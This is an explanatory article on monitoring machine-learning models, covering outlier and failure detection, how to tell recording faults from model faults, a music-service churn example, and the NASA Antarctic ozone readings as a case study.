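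Their results for brightened photographs show how much the two standards can differ. An image classifier was right on 93.7 percent of photographs at normal brightness and 80.4 percent at twice the brightness. Given 1,000 photographs of each kind, it would make 63 mistakes on the normal ones and 196 on the brightened ones. A detector that perfectly identified brightened photographs would flag all 1,000 of them, catching 196 of the 259 mistakes, or 76 percent, but also rejecting 804 correct predictions.

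Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect origin detector for two networks and 27 sets of outliers. When the outliers belonged to new classes, the model was always wrong about them, so every flag was justified. In most cases, the detector still missed more than 7 percent of the model's errors, because those errors were on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the outliers were altered images of known classes or adversarial inputs.

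Under this standard, whether an input is an outlier also depends on the model. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) propose accepting a sketch of a known object if the classifier recognises it and rejecting it otherwise. The same sketch could then be an outlier for one model but not for another. They found that the maximum softmax probability often beat more advanced scores at detecting the classifier's mistakes, both on ordinary images and on unfamiliar images of known classes.

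*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from a larger comparison. It measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds. None of the published methods it tested beat the simple softmax scores across a realistic range of failures. When a classifier received new subtypes of the classes it knew, the average error was 10.5 percent with the maximum softmax probability and 15.9 percent with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better when the inputs were entirely unlike the training data. For a classifier of house numbers that received everyday photographs, it lowered the average error from 5.3 to 4.9 percent.

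Jaeger and colleagues also found that very confident predictions can round to a probability of exactly 1, so the detector can no longer rank them. In one of their tests, switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers reduced the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions from 0.949 to 0.859.

So model uncertainty is suitable for finding wrong predictions, but a monitor built on it will miss some changes in the data. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) present a drift detector that uses only the model's confidence. They write that it will probably not detect changes in the data that don't affect the model's performance.

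Feature scores may also find some mistakes. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (a 2020 paper) reports that inputs that lead to ordinary mistakes tend to have improbable internal features. So the families of score overlap in practice, though they measure different things.

Origin still matters. If the quiet customer's phone has stopped sending logs and the customer happens to leave anyway, the prediction was right, but the company still has a recording fault to repair. In safety work, a correct answer may not be enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* points out that a system's safety case depends on the conditions it was designed for, so its guarantees may not hold under other conditions.

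A team that wants to catch both mistakes and outliers can use two scores. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best rule for rejecting inputs must trade off finding mistakes against finding outliers. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that accepts a prediction only if its outlier score and its confidence each pass a threshold. The measure was F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of ordinary inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. With confidence alone, an image classifier scored 67.4 when the outliers resembled its training data and 57.0 when they did not. Adding the best outlier score raised these figures to 67.7 and 59.2.

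Even these small gains are overstated, because the thresholds were the best ones for the test data, so adding a second score could not make the results worse. In a more realistic check, the group chose thresholds using one set of outliers and applied them to another. F1 was 26.0 with both scores, 24.9 with the outlier score alone and 24.4 with confidence alone.

### Outliers for a language model

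The classifiers in these experiments have training sets whose contents can be listed. A general-purpose language model learns from an enormous mixture of text that the companies using the model usually cannot inspect. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this broad training makes many subjects less unusual for the model, but it's hard to state exactly which subjects the training covers.

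The most direct score for text is perplexity, which is a density score. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}))

where the probability is the one that the model gives to each token after reading those before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. If the last probability is 0.01 instead, it is 6.3. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that a change of language, subject or task can raise perplexity and make a language model less accurate.

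Perplexity is an average, so a strange passage in a long text may barely change it. If 990 tokens of a prompt are as predictable as those in the first four-token example and the other ten each have a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises only from 2.8 to 2.9. Those ten tokens might be a misspelt name or an instruction someone planted to misdirect the model.

Researchers have also adapted classifier scores such as energy to language models, according to another survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). But a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and several of them can begin the same answer. If "Yes" and "Correct" each have a probability of 0.5, the maximum softmax score is only 0.5, even though the two tokens give the same answer and their probabilities add up to 1.

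Experimenters create the missing reference data themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small language model trained from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typing errors. The experimenters then add typing errors to a chosen share of the words, producing inputs that were almost certainly absent from the training data. This method wouldn't work on a large commercial model, whose training data presumably includes millions of typing errors.

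Others define outliers relative to a task. In one test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), a model has to pretend that it doesn't know the Harry Potter books. The ordinary prompts contain passages of 10 to 64 words, and the outliers include 128-word passages and differently worded questions. A 128-word passage is not unusual in a language model's training data, so it is an outlier only relative to the other prompts in the test.

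A company could do the same with its own traffic. Suppose the music service runs a support chatbot on a general-purpose language model and uses the past three months of customer questions as reference data. A question about Roman law would be an outlier relative to that data, although the model could probably answer it well. A question about a refund would look ordinary even if the refund policy had changed that morning and the model was going to answer with the old one.

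The wording of the questions is only part of what can change. *From Approximation to Emergence* also counts the user's goals and the form of the interaction as part of the distribution. If customers start asking the chatbot to cancel subscriptions for them instead of explaining how to do it, their messages may look much the same, but the model now has to do a different task. Users also adapt their prompts to the model's answers, so the model itself can help make the reference data out of date.

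## What counts as a data problem and what as a model problem

A flag has five possible explanations, and each needs a different response. Defining them is easier if we separate the true values of a customer's features from the recorded values, which the model uses to compute its prediction. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls the true values X and the recorded values X*. For the quiet customer, X* is 0 seconds of music last month, but X could be 0 or about 30 hours.

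| Explanation | Definition | Example | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording fault | X* differs from X | The phone stopped sending its logs, so X* is 0 for a customer who still listens every day | Repair the recording, then recompute the feature and the prediction |
| Unfamiliar input | X* equals X, but the model did not learn to handle inputs of this kind | The first customers on a new family plan, where five people share an account | Ask a person or use a fallback, meaning a simpler or safer response than the model's prediction, and collect examples for retraining |
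| Model fault | X* equals X and the input is ordinary, but the prediction is wrong or odd | After a bad update, the model gives a steady listener a 95 percent chance of leaving | Return to the previous version of the model or correct the new one |
| Harmless rarity | X* equals X and the input is unusual, but the model is right | The café that plays music 23 hours a day | Accept the prediction |
| Detector error | X* equals X, the input is ordinary and the model is right | A typical student, flagged because the detector's reference sample has no students, although the training data have thousands | Correct the detector's reference data or its threshold |

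A recording fault is a data problem, while unfamiliar inputs and model faults are model problems. Detector errors and rare but harmless inputs are false alarms, because nothing is wrong with the request or the prediction.

Data problems and model problems need different responses. Retraining the model won't bring back logs that a phone has stopped sending, and there may be nothing in the pipeline to repair if the data changed because the company launched a family plan. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) warn that errors in the input data can cancel any gains in a model's accuracy.

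A monitor's reference data can also cause it to miss errors. One of the image classifiers in Guérin and colleagues' study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A monitor that learns from all the training images treats the classifier's internal features for those 127 as normal. When they left such mistakes out of one monitor's reference data, the share of the models' errors that it caught rose from 75 to 77 percent on average, and the share of its flags that were correct stayed at about 68 percent.

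Several of the definitions depend on whether the model is right, which is hard to judge when the prediction is a probability. If the model gives the café a 10 percent chance of leaving and the café leaves, the estimate may still have been good. Checking it would require a group of similar customers, to see whether about 10 percent of them leave, and a rare customer may not have such a group.

People also disagree about what counts as a correct prediction. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, e-commerce and other industries, and two of the groups described this tension. Data scientists wanted predictions to match how often the outcome occurs in the population, while business staff judged them by the company's requirements, such as a steady rate of actions.

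No sharp boundary separates an unfamiliar input from a model fault. Guérin and colleagues tested a classifier on brightened photographs. It classified 80 percent of them correctly at twice the normal brightness, 55 percent at three times and 38 percent at four times, with no obvious level at which a photograph became unfamiliar.

An input can also look ordinary to a person but lack what the model needs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check for a model that helps aircraft land. The check rejects a prediction if the internal features that the model's predictions depend on are absent, even if the picture looks valid and the model is confident. Such a picture is best classed as an unfamiliar input, because familiarity depends on what the model has learned rather than on how the picture looks to people.

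### Hard cases

A feature may be computed differently in training and in use. Suppose the training code counts the days since a customer's last login up to the last day of the month, while the live code runs a day later and counts up to the first of the next month. A customer who logged in on the last day of the month gets a 0 from the training code and a 1 from the live code. Each number is correct by its own rule, but the model was trained on values from the training code, so the live value is a recording fault. The remedy is to make the two programs agree. An outlier detector would probably never flag the fault, because 1 is a common value.

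So a recording is correct, for the model's purposes, if it follows the rules that produced the training data. Suppose, for example, that the log has always lost a tenth of all plays. The model learned from the incomplete log, so the losses may do little harm. If an engineer repairs the log, the live inputs become more accurate but no longer match the training data, and the predictions may get worse until someone retrains the model.

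Suppose an app update changes the unit for listening time from seconds to minutes. A customer who listens for an hour a day used to have a daily value of 3,600 and now has 60. The new value is correct in minutes, but the model receives only the number and treats it as 60 seconds. This is also a recording fault, but unlike an empty log, it is unusually easy to repair, because multiplying by 60 recovers the value in seconds.

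A schema lists the types and ranges of values that a system accepts, but a real value can fall outside those ranges. On 20 April 2020, the main US crude oil futures contract settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. According to *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), an order from the CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, the broker's price feed rejected negative prices for two related contracts as errors. The exchange had been warning since early April that prices could go negative, but the broker had not finished changing its system.

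The negative price was a correct record of a rare event, so the rule that rejected it needed correcting. If a model had used prices from that feed, its owners would also have had to find out whether it could handle prices below zero. The price would have been a harmless rarity if the model could handle it, and an unfamiliar input if it couldn't. By rejecting true values, the feed also created a recording fault downstream, because the broker's credit system never received the negative prices and so overstated the value of customers' accounts.

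An input can have a data problem and a model problem at the same time. Suppose the music service opens in Japan, and the pipeline records a monthly fee of 1,500 yen as 1,500 dollars. The detector flags the fee, and an engineer adds the currency conversion. The fee becomes about 10 dollars, which is ordinary, so the flag disappears. But the model was never trained on data from Japanese customers, and it may still be wrong about them. The fee still has to be corrected first, because nobody can judge how well the model handles an input until the input is correct.

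Leest and colleagues simulated a churn model over twelve weeks to show how such combinations develop. They added five recording faults to data in which customers were already changing. In week 6, an operation that adds customers' profiles to their records was failing for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model. In week 9, correcting a change in monetary units was by far the most valuable repair, but a test that did not account for the change in customers estimated that it would make the model slightly worse.

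In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening data with current data would have lowered the model's F1, a measure of accuracy. A larger share of the customers it expected to leave would have left, but it would have missed more of those who left. A recording fault can therefore be real, large and correctly identified without being the first thing to fix.

**Adversarial inputs** can be data problems or model problems, depending on what the attacker changes. If somebody alters the pixels after a camera takes a picture, X* no longer equals X. A sticker on a real traffic sign is recorded correctly, but the sign becomes an unfamiliar input if the model can't handle it. In either case, the company may also want to block the attacker.

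### Why the input does not reveal the source

A detector computes its outlier score from X* and may also use the prediction, which the model computes from X* too. A strange prediction can reveal a damaged model, but it can't provide information about X that is missing from X*. Two customers with the same X* get the same prediction and the same outlier score, even if one has stopped listening and the other listens every day.

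Leest and colleagues describe how this can happen in a churn model. The pipeline matches each customer to a list of plays by joining two tables on the customer identifier. If the identifiers no longer match for some customers, the join finds no plays for them and the pipeline fills in 0. Customers who stop listening also get a 0. Recorded activity falls in both cases, but only a real fall in listening makes customers more likely to cancel.

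By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value given the recorded one depends on two things:

P(X | X*) ∝ P(X* | X) P(X)

P(X) describes what customers do, and P(X* | X) describes how the pipeline records it. A single X* is not enough to estimate either. Suppose the music service has 10,000 customers who usually listen every day, and 200 of them stop in a typical month. In a normal month, the service also loses the logs of ten of the other 9,800. This produces 210 zeros, 95 percent of them real. In a month when a join fails for 980 of the others, there are 1,180 zeros, and only 17 percent are real. The quiet customer's zero has the same outlier score in both months, but it is almost certainly real in the first and probably false in the second.

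The number of zeros differs between the two months, so a drift check would detect the change. But 980 customers might really have stopped listening at once, for instance because a popular artist's music left the service. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, similarly notes that drift tests often give little information about whether a shift comes from a parsing error or seasonal change.

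Photographs can be ambiguous in the same way. A very bright picture could be a correct record of strong sunlight or the result of a faulty exposure setting. Guérin and colleagues list both sensor failures and changes in external conditions as causes of covariate shift, so good results on their brightened photographs don't show that a detector can tell the two apart.

There are exceptions, such as a record of a customer listening for 25 hours in a day, which must be a recording fault. But recognizing the fault requires knowing that a day has 24 hours, and a detector that only measures distance might give 25 hours nearly the same score as the café's 23. People can also be wrong about what is impossible, as the oil prices showed. Including metadata in the input, such as the time of the phone's last contact, would make the quiet customer's zero easier to explain, but someone would have to think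 of that fault in advance.

In five of the seven focus groups, practitioners could easily detect that a distribution had shifted but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless changes. One team expected about 5 percent of its model's predictions to be positive. If the share jumped to 20 percent, a member said, "either something is wrong with our population or something is wrong with the model". A fault in the recorded data could also cause such a jump, and six of the seven groups reported problems of that kind.

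Tracing a shift through the system can narrow down the possible causes, but it doesn't always identify the actual one. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for doing this, and one of its possible results is "cannot determine". In that case, the cause could still be a hidden fault in the system or an unrecorded event outside it.

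### What happens when a method assumes the wrong source

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* shows how much the source of a shift matters. In one experiment, Leest and colleagues compared two existing methods for estimating a churn model's performance before the labels arrive. Both use an older batch of customers whose labels are known. One method in effect assumes that the customers have changed, and the other that the way their data is recorded has changed.

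Both methods estimated the model's F1, which here combines the share of predicted leavers who really leave with the share of leavers that the model predicts:

F1 = 2 × correctly predicted leavers / (predicted leavers + actual leavers)

An invented example shows how the methods differ. The older batch has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 have zero activity and 900 are active. Sixty of the inactive customers leave, as do 45 of the active ones. The model predicts that everyone with zero activity will leave, so its F1 is 2 × 60 / (100 + 105), or 0.59. The new batch also has 1,000 customers but no labels yet, and 300 of them have a recorded activity of zero.

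Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. It reweights the customers in the older batch to match the new batch's mix of features. Each customer with zero activity counts three times, and each active customer counts 700/900, or 0.78 times. With these weights, an estimated 180 of the 300 customers with zero activity will leave, along with 35 of the 700 active customers. That gives an F1 of 2 × 180 / (300 + 215), or 0.70, which is correct if 200 more customers really have stopped listening and they leave as often as earlier inactive customers did.

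Optimal transport, as Leest and colleagues use it, assumes that the way data is recorded has changed but the outcomes haven't. It pairs each new customer with an earlier one, keeping the total difference in features as small as possible, and gives the new customer the earlier one's label. Here, 100 of the zeros are paired with the 100 earlier zeros. The other 200 must be paired with active customers, only 5 percent of whom leave. The resulting estimate is that 70 of the 300 zeros and 105 customers in total will leave, which gives an F1 of 2 × 70 / (300 + 105), or 0.35. This estimate is correct if a failed join has given 200 active customers a false zero.

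The new inputs are identical in both cases, but the right answer is 0.70 in one and 0.35 in the other. Each method gives the same estimate in both cases, so it is right in one and off by 0.35 in the other.

Leest and colleagues tested the methods on a model of customer churn at a music streaming service. To simulate the behaviour change, they created batches with more low-activity customers. To simulate the join failure, they set the activity features of a random half of the customers to zero. A third kind of batch combined both changes. The table shows the average difference between the estimated and actual F1 over 30 random draws, along with the error from assuming that F1 had not changed.

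| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording, through a failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was true, but did worse than using no method when it was false. Importance weighting was off by 0.16 after the join failure, because it treated active customers with false zeros as if they were as likely to leave as customers who had really stopped listening. Optimal transport was off by 0.41 after the behaviour change, because it gave newly inactive customers the labels of active ones.

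When both changes happened together, assuming no change was the best of the three. This may be partly luck, because the two changes may have had opposite effects that partly cancelled out. In the invented example, the behaviour change raises F1 from 0.59 to 0.70, and the join failure lowers it to 0.35.

A method that reproduces both changes can do better. In a larger set of tests on KKBox's churn data, Leest and colleagues simulated missing values while the customers were also changing. Their combined method had an average F1 error of 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting, 0.112 for assuming no change and 0.157 for optimal transport. It copies the recording fault onto the older data, then reweights the customers using features that the fault has not affected. However, the researchers specified the fault in advance, whereas a company would first have to identify it. The errors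 were larger when they simulated four faults at once and specified only some of them.

All of these tests used simulated faults and whole batches of customers. A team deciding about one flagged customer has even less evidence, because a single zero has no distribution to examine.

### The Antarctic ozone readings

In 1984, NASA scientists faced this problem with satellite measurements of ozone over Antarctica. In the popular version, they had programmed their computer to discard very low readings and so missed the ozone hole, the severe thinning of the ozone layer that British scientists reported in May 1985. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text, explains that the satellite collected so much data that the scientists told the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

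Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, investigated the story that NASA's software had thrown away ozone data. Pukelsheim, a statistician, could not remember where the story had come from, and colleagues who had heard it could not provide any facts, so Pukelsheim wrote to NASA. Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, replied that the software never threw data away. It flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, as possibly wrong. According to McPeters, the story began when a colleague not directly involved in the processing gave an incorrect answer on television.

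The limit had a technical reason. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), Bhartia and McPeters explain that the satellite measured ultraviolet light, and an algorithm converted this into an amount of ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units, so the algorithm could not reliably process readings far outside that range. McPeters also considered the limit reasonable because nobody had reliably measured less than 180 units before 1983.

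The team was running about nine months behind, so it didn't process the readings from October 1983 until the middle of 1984. The number of flags for low ozone then rose suddenly. The team first suspected the instrument or the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled out both. It then compared the readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported a normal value of about 300 units, while the satellite showed less than 180.

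The station's data were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and the station later withdrew them. New readings from the South Pole in October 1984 agreed with the satellite data. In December, the team submitted a summary of its findings for a conference the following August, but the British paper came out first.

Joe Farman, who led the British work, gave an account less favourable to NASA in an interview that a reader quotes in the comments below Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). Farman said that NASA had been flagging about 70 percent of the October data and that nobody was looking at it, but he agreed that NASA had not deleted the readings. Bhartia and McPeters were describing their own team's conduct, so their account needs some independent support. The conference summary provides that support because the team submitted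 it five months before the British paper appeared.

Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often repeated the popular story, concludes that poor communication mainly caused the delay. The British group had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellite data could confirm its low readings. The letter went to a centre that didn't manage the satellite instruments, and NASA had not yet processed the relevant data anyway.

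By the definitions above, the low readings were unfamiliar inputs. The satellite had measured the light correctly, but the algorithm had no profile for an atmosphere with so little ozone. The team responded appropriately by extending the profiles to lower ozone amounts and reprocessing the readings, which it could do because the software had kept them. The resulting values were not exact, but later maps made with better profiles show much the same pattern.

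The recording fault was in the South Pole data that the team used as a check. A lower limit of 180 units would not have caught it, because the false readings of 300 looked normal.

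## How the source of an outlier is traced

The ozone team looked for a fault in its satellite, compared the readings with a ground station's and then reprocessed them. A company can trace a flagged request in much the same way:

1. Compare the input with the prediction to find out which of them is unusual.
2. Check the record for format errors, missing values, wrong units and odd timestamps.
3. Read the metadata that the pipeline stored when it computed the features.
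4. Compare the suspicious value with an independent source.
5. If the input was wrong, correct it and run it through the model again.
6. Look for similar flags that share a device, region or software release.

The early steps use data the company usually has at hand. Consulting an independent source may take longer, especially if another team owns it.

### Comparing the input with the prediction

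A prediction is unusual if the model rarely makes it for similar inputs, or if it is far from the model's earlier predictions for the same customer.

| | Usual prediction | Unusual prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | Nothing looks wrong. But the input may contain a false value that looks plausible, or the model may be confidently wrong. | Suspect a model fault, such as a bad update. But the model may be reacting to an odd combination of features that the detector missed. |
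| **Unusual input** | Suspect a harmless rarity, such as the café. But the model may be ignoring a value that should have changed its prediction. | The odd value is probably driving the prediction. It could be a recording fault, an unfamiliar input or a rare but real event. |

The quiet customer belongs in the bottom right cell because the zero is unusual for someone who used to listen every day, and the estimated chance of leaving rose from 6 to 70 percent. This cell has the most possible explanations, and the input alone is not enough to tell which one is correct.

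The choice of reference data can also put a request in the wrong cell. Many customers listen to nothing in a given month, so a detector that ignores this customer's history might treat the zero as usual. The request would then move to the top right cell, and an engineer might waste a day looking for a fault in the model. A quick test is to run the same input through the previous version of the model. If that version also gives about 70 percent, a recent update is probably not the cause.

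### Checking the record and its metadata

A schema check would accept the quiet customer's zero, since any number of seconds from 0 to 2,592,000 is possible in 30 days. The raw log is more useful because it shows whether the app reported a zero or the code replaced a missing value with zero. Checking the units is less useful here, since zero seconds is also zero minutes.

The timestamps show when the plays stopped. Yang and Yuan found that listening among departing KKBox customers typically declined over about a month, so an abrupt stop might suggest a recording fault. This evidence is weak, though, because their curves are group averages, which would also decline gradually if many customers stopped abruptly on different days.

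Leest and colleagues describe six common recording faults and the metadata that can reveal them:

| Fault | Example in a churn model | Useful metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Age is blank for more customers than before | A flag for missing values, set before the code fills them in |
| Failed join | Some customers match no row in the profile table, so they lose both age and country | Whether the join found a match for each customer |
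| Stale snapshot | The daily summary of listening did not refresh | The snapshot's age |
| Delayed events | Recent plays have not reached the running totals | The delay between the last processed event and the prediction |
| Changed mapping | The same payment code now becomes a different payment type | The original code, stored beside the feature |
| Workflow update | A new release changes how the pipeline computes several billing features | The version that computed each row |

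The meaning of a join flag depends on the table. Every customer should have a row in the profile table, so a missing match there is a fault. But a customer who played nothing has no rows in the listening log, so a join with that log finds no match even when everything works. For that customer, the time when the phone last contacted the log server is more informative.

### Finding an independent source

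A second record helps only if the same fault could not have corrupted both. For example, the music service's servers could keep their own count of the songs they send to each phone. If they sent 600 songs to the quiet customer last month, the zero is almost certainly false. If they sent none, the zero is probably true, although a customer who plays downloaded songs wouldn't show up in the servers' count either. The independent source can also be wrong, as the South Pole station was.

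*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into an algorithm called CALI. It uses a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which. In the music service, a customer's habits influence listening, and listening influences how many songs the servers send. A false zero is too low for both the customer's habits and the 600 songs sent, so it breaks both relationships. One recording fault would explain both breaks, whereas a real change would require two separate coincidences, so CALI favours the recording fault. If the customer really stops listening, the zero is still surprising given the customer's habits, but it matches the servers' count, so only one relationship breaks, which suggests a real change.

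Suhr and colleagues ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record listed a distance of 9.4 miles for a 12-second trip that cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. CALI classified the distance as a recording fault. Another trip cost $52 for 1.8 miles, and CALI correctly attributed this to a change in how the fare was set, since the trip had the flat fare for JFK airport. These examples illustrate the method but don't show how often it is right, because Suhr and colleagues chose them from its most confident results.

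On the Causal Chambers benchmark, CALI ranked 90 percent of the true causes of medium-strength anomalies at the top when it had the correct graph. It did worse when it had to learn the graph from data. On another dataset with weaker anomalies, CALI and all the methods compared with it did poorly.

If nothing else on record depends on the suspicious value, CALI cannot distinguish a recording fault from a real change, however much data it has. CALI also assumes that the recorded value does not itself influence later events. The churn system violates this assumption once the false zero triggers an offer. If the customer then renews at half price, the renewal is partly a result of the recording fault and is weak evidence of how much the customer was listening.

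### Replaying the input and finding similar cases

Before correcting anything, the engineer should reproduce the original 70 percent from the stored input. If the result differs, the model or the code around it has probably changed since, and that change would distort the comparison.

The engineer then replaces the zero with the best available value, recomputes every feature that depends on it, including the change from the previous month, and reruns the model. If the estimate returns to about 6 percent, the false zero explains the odd prediction. If it stays near 70 percent, something else is also wrong. Neither result proves that the new prediction is right.

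Similar flags can show how far a fault extends. Suppose the service has 10,000 customers, of whom 2,000 have installed a new version of the app. This month, 340 of those 2,000 (17 percent) have a sudden zero, compared with 160 of the other 8,000 (2 percent). At that 2 percent rate, only about 40 of the 2,000 would have a sudden zero, so the release probably accounts for the other 300. If a customer has the new version and a sudden zero, there is therefore about an 88 percent chance (300 of 340) that the release caused it.

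However, the release might have caused real zeros. If the new app crashes whenever someone presses play, its users really have stopped listening. The zeros would cluster in the same way, but the log would be correct. Checking the servers' count could distinguish the two cases.

The pattern across groups can also help trace the source. One team in the focus groups held by Leest and colleagues had seen predictions shift for every customer group, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. The team took this as an early sign of an internal fault, and the cause was an outage in a system that supplied its data.

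### Two endings for the quiet customer

In one version of the story, the last play in the log is from 29 January, and the phone installed the new app that evening. The phone has not contacted the log server since, but the music servers have sent it 610 songs. The engineer replaces the zero with about 30 hours of listening, and the estimate falls from 70 to 7 percent. Because the fault is in the recording, the team repairs the app, marks the false zeros as missing and recomputes the predictions for everyone else affected.

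In the other version, the phone contacted the log server this morning and reported no plays. The listening snapshot is up to date, the pipeline has not changed, and the number of other customers with a sudden zero is not unusual. The servers have sent no songs since 29 January, and the phone holds no downloads. There is nothing to correct, so the replay gives 70 percent again.

Here the zero is correct, so the company has to judge whether the model can handle it. The training data include many inactive customers, so an estimate of 70 percent is plausible, and the flagged case is probably rare but harmless.

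### Using information from outside the model

Most of these checks rely on information beyond the model's features, predictions and labels, which Leest and colleagues call context in their survey of 94 studies. They classify context by which part of the system it describes, what kind of information it gives and what form it takes. For example, a holiday calendar describes the outside world, and a pipeline's version number describes the technical system.

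The survey describes a hypothetical investigation at an online shop that uses a churn model to decide which customers get a retention offer. Offers rise by 22 percent in a week, and the marketing team can't explain why. The model was retrained four days earlier, so it is probably not out of date. But customers' recorded activity has fallen, which would raise their estimated risk of leaving.

The team first looks for an outside cause. Customers' ages have not changed, and there was no public holiday. Activity has fallen in every segment, so a competitor's campaign aimed at young adults would not fully explain the drop. The team then traces the activity feature back to the table of customer sessions and learns from a message on the company's chat system that new tracking software stores session lengths in a new field. The old field is now empty for about 35 percent of events, and the feature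 code drops those sessions.

To check whether the software update is the cause, the team reruns the calculation on data from before the update, and activity, churn scores and offers return to normal. This does not confirm the cause, because older data would also look normal if customers had really become less active since then. A better test would be to recompute the same week's activity from the new field.

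Real teams often lack the information that makes this investigation quick. Only two of the seven focus groups had diagrams showing how data flowed through their pipelines. One used its diagram to find the filter that had reduced its sample. A team without a diagram spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change. It recorded configuration versions, but nobody had connected them to the monitoring alerts. Another team took a few months to discover that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data.

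### What feature attributions can show

A feature attribution divides a prediction, or an outlier score, among the features that contributed to it. The popular method SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result.

Suppose the quiet customer's estimate rose by 64 points, and SHAP attributes 60 of them to the number of seconds played. The engineer then knows which feature to check first. But SHAP works from the recorded value, so it would attribute the same 60 points whether the zero was correct or not.

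Shapley values can also mislead about which features matter. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that a feature can affect a prediction and still get a value of zero. The same problem occurs in a small invented model with two yes-or-no features, A and B, whose four combinations are equally common. The output is 1 whenever A is yes. When A is no, the output is 0 if B is yes and 4 if B is no.

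When A and B are both yes, A alone guarantees an output of 1. The average output over all cases is 1.5. Adding A first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, while adding it after B raises it from 0.5 to 1. A's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.5 and +0.5, which is 0. B's is −0.5, although changing B would not affect this prediction.

Attributing an outlier score to particular features is also difficult. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) tested three methods that detected anomalies in time series well but were hardly better than chance at identifying the affected measurements. They did worst on disk faults, which affected an average of 4 to 12 measurements, and best on a fault that affected about 140. A team looking for a single broken feature would probably get little help from these methods.

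One possible reason is that many attribution methods vary features as if they were independent. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) identifies this as a weakness in complex systems. For the quiet customer, such a method might test an impossible month with 30 hours of listening and no songs played.

*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) uses a known causal graph to trace an outlier to its source. The method scores how surprising each value is given the values that directly influence it. If a customer's listening time is zero, it isn't surprising that the number of songs is also zero, so the outlier is traced to the listening time. The method assumes that the usual relationships still hold during the anomaly.

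Leest and colleagues propose extending attribution to the whole system, including the pipeline and the outside world. An engineer would first find the responsible subsystem, then the component within it, and would look for an outside cause if neither step found a fault. The proposal is unproven in practice, and none of the practitioners in the focus groups used such causal graphs in production.

Attributions can also reveal changes across many requests. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) trained a model on the product of two unrelated features, then made the features slightly correlated. Testing each feature separately found no change, but their attributions clearly changed. When a feature that the model didn't need shifted, the attributions stayed the same, so monitoring them could spare a team an unnecessary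 alert.

The advantage over simpler methods may be small. In another of Mougan Navarro's tests, the attribution monitor's score had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the shift, while a comparison of the model's predictions reached 0.97. Attributions can also change while the distribution of predictions stays the same, for example when a model adds two features and their ranges swap. Attributions cannot reveal concept shift without labels, because the same model gives the same attributions for the same inputs, whatever the true outcomes are.

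### Estimating what a repair is worth

Once a team has identified a fault, it needs to know how much damage the fault is doing. The current labels may be weeks away, so Leest and colleagues use their combined method, which works as follows on older data with known labels:

1. Copy the fault onto the older data. If 20 percent of joins now fail, remove the same features from 20 percent of the older rows and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does.
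2. Give each older customer a weight so that the group resembles today's customers, using only data that the fault has not affected.
3. Run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known labels. The result is an estimate of the model's current performance.
4. Repeat the test without the fault. The difference between the two results is the repair gain.

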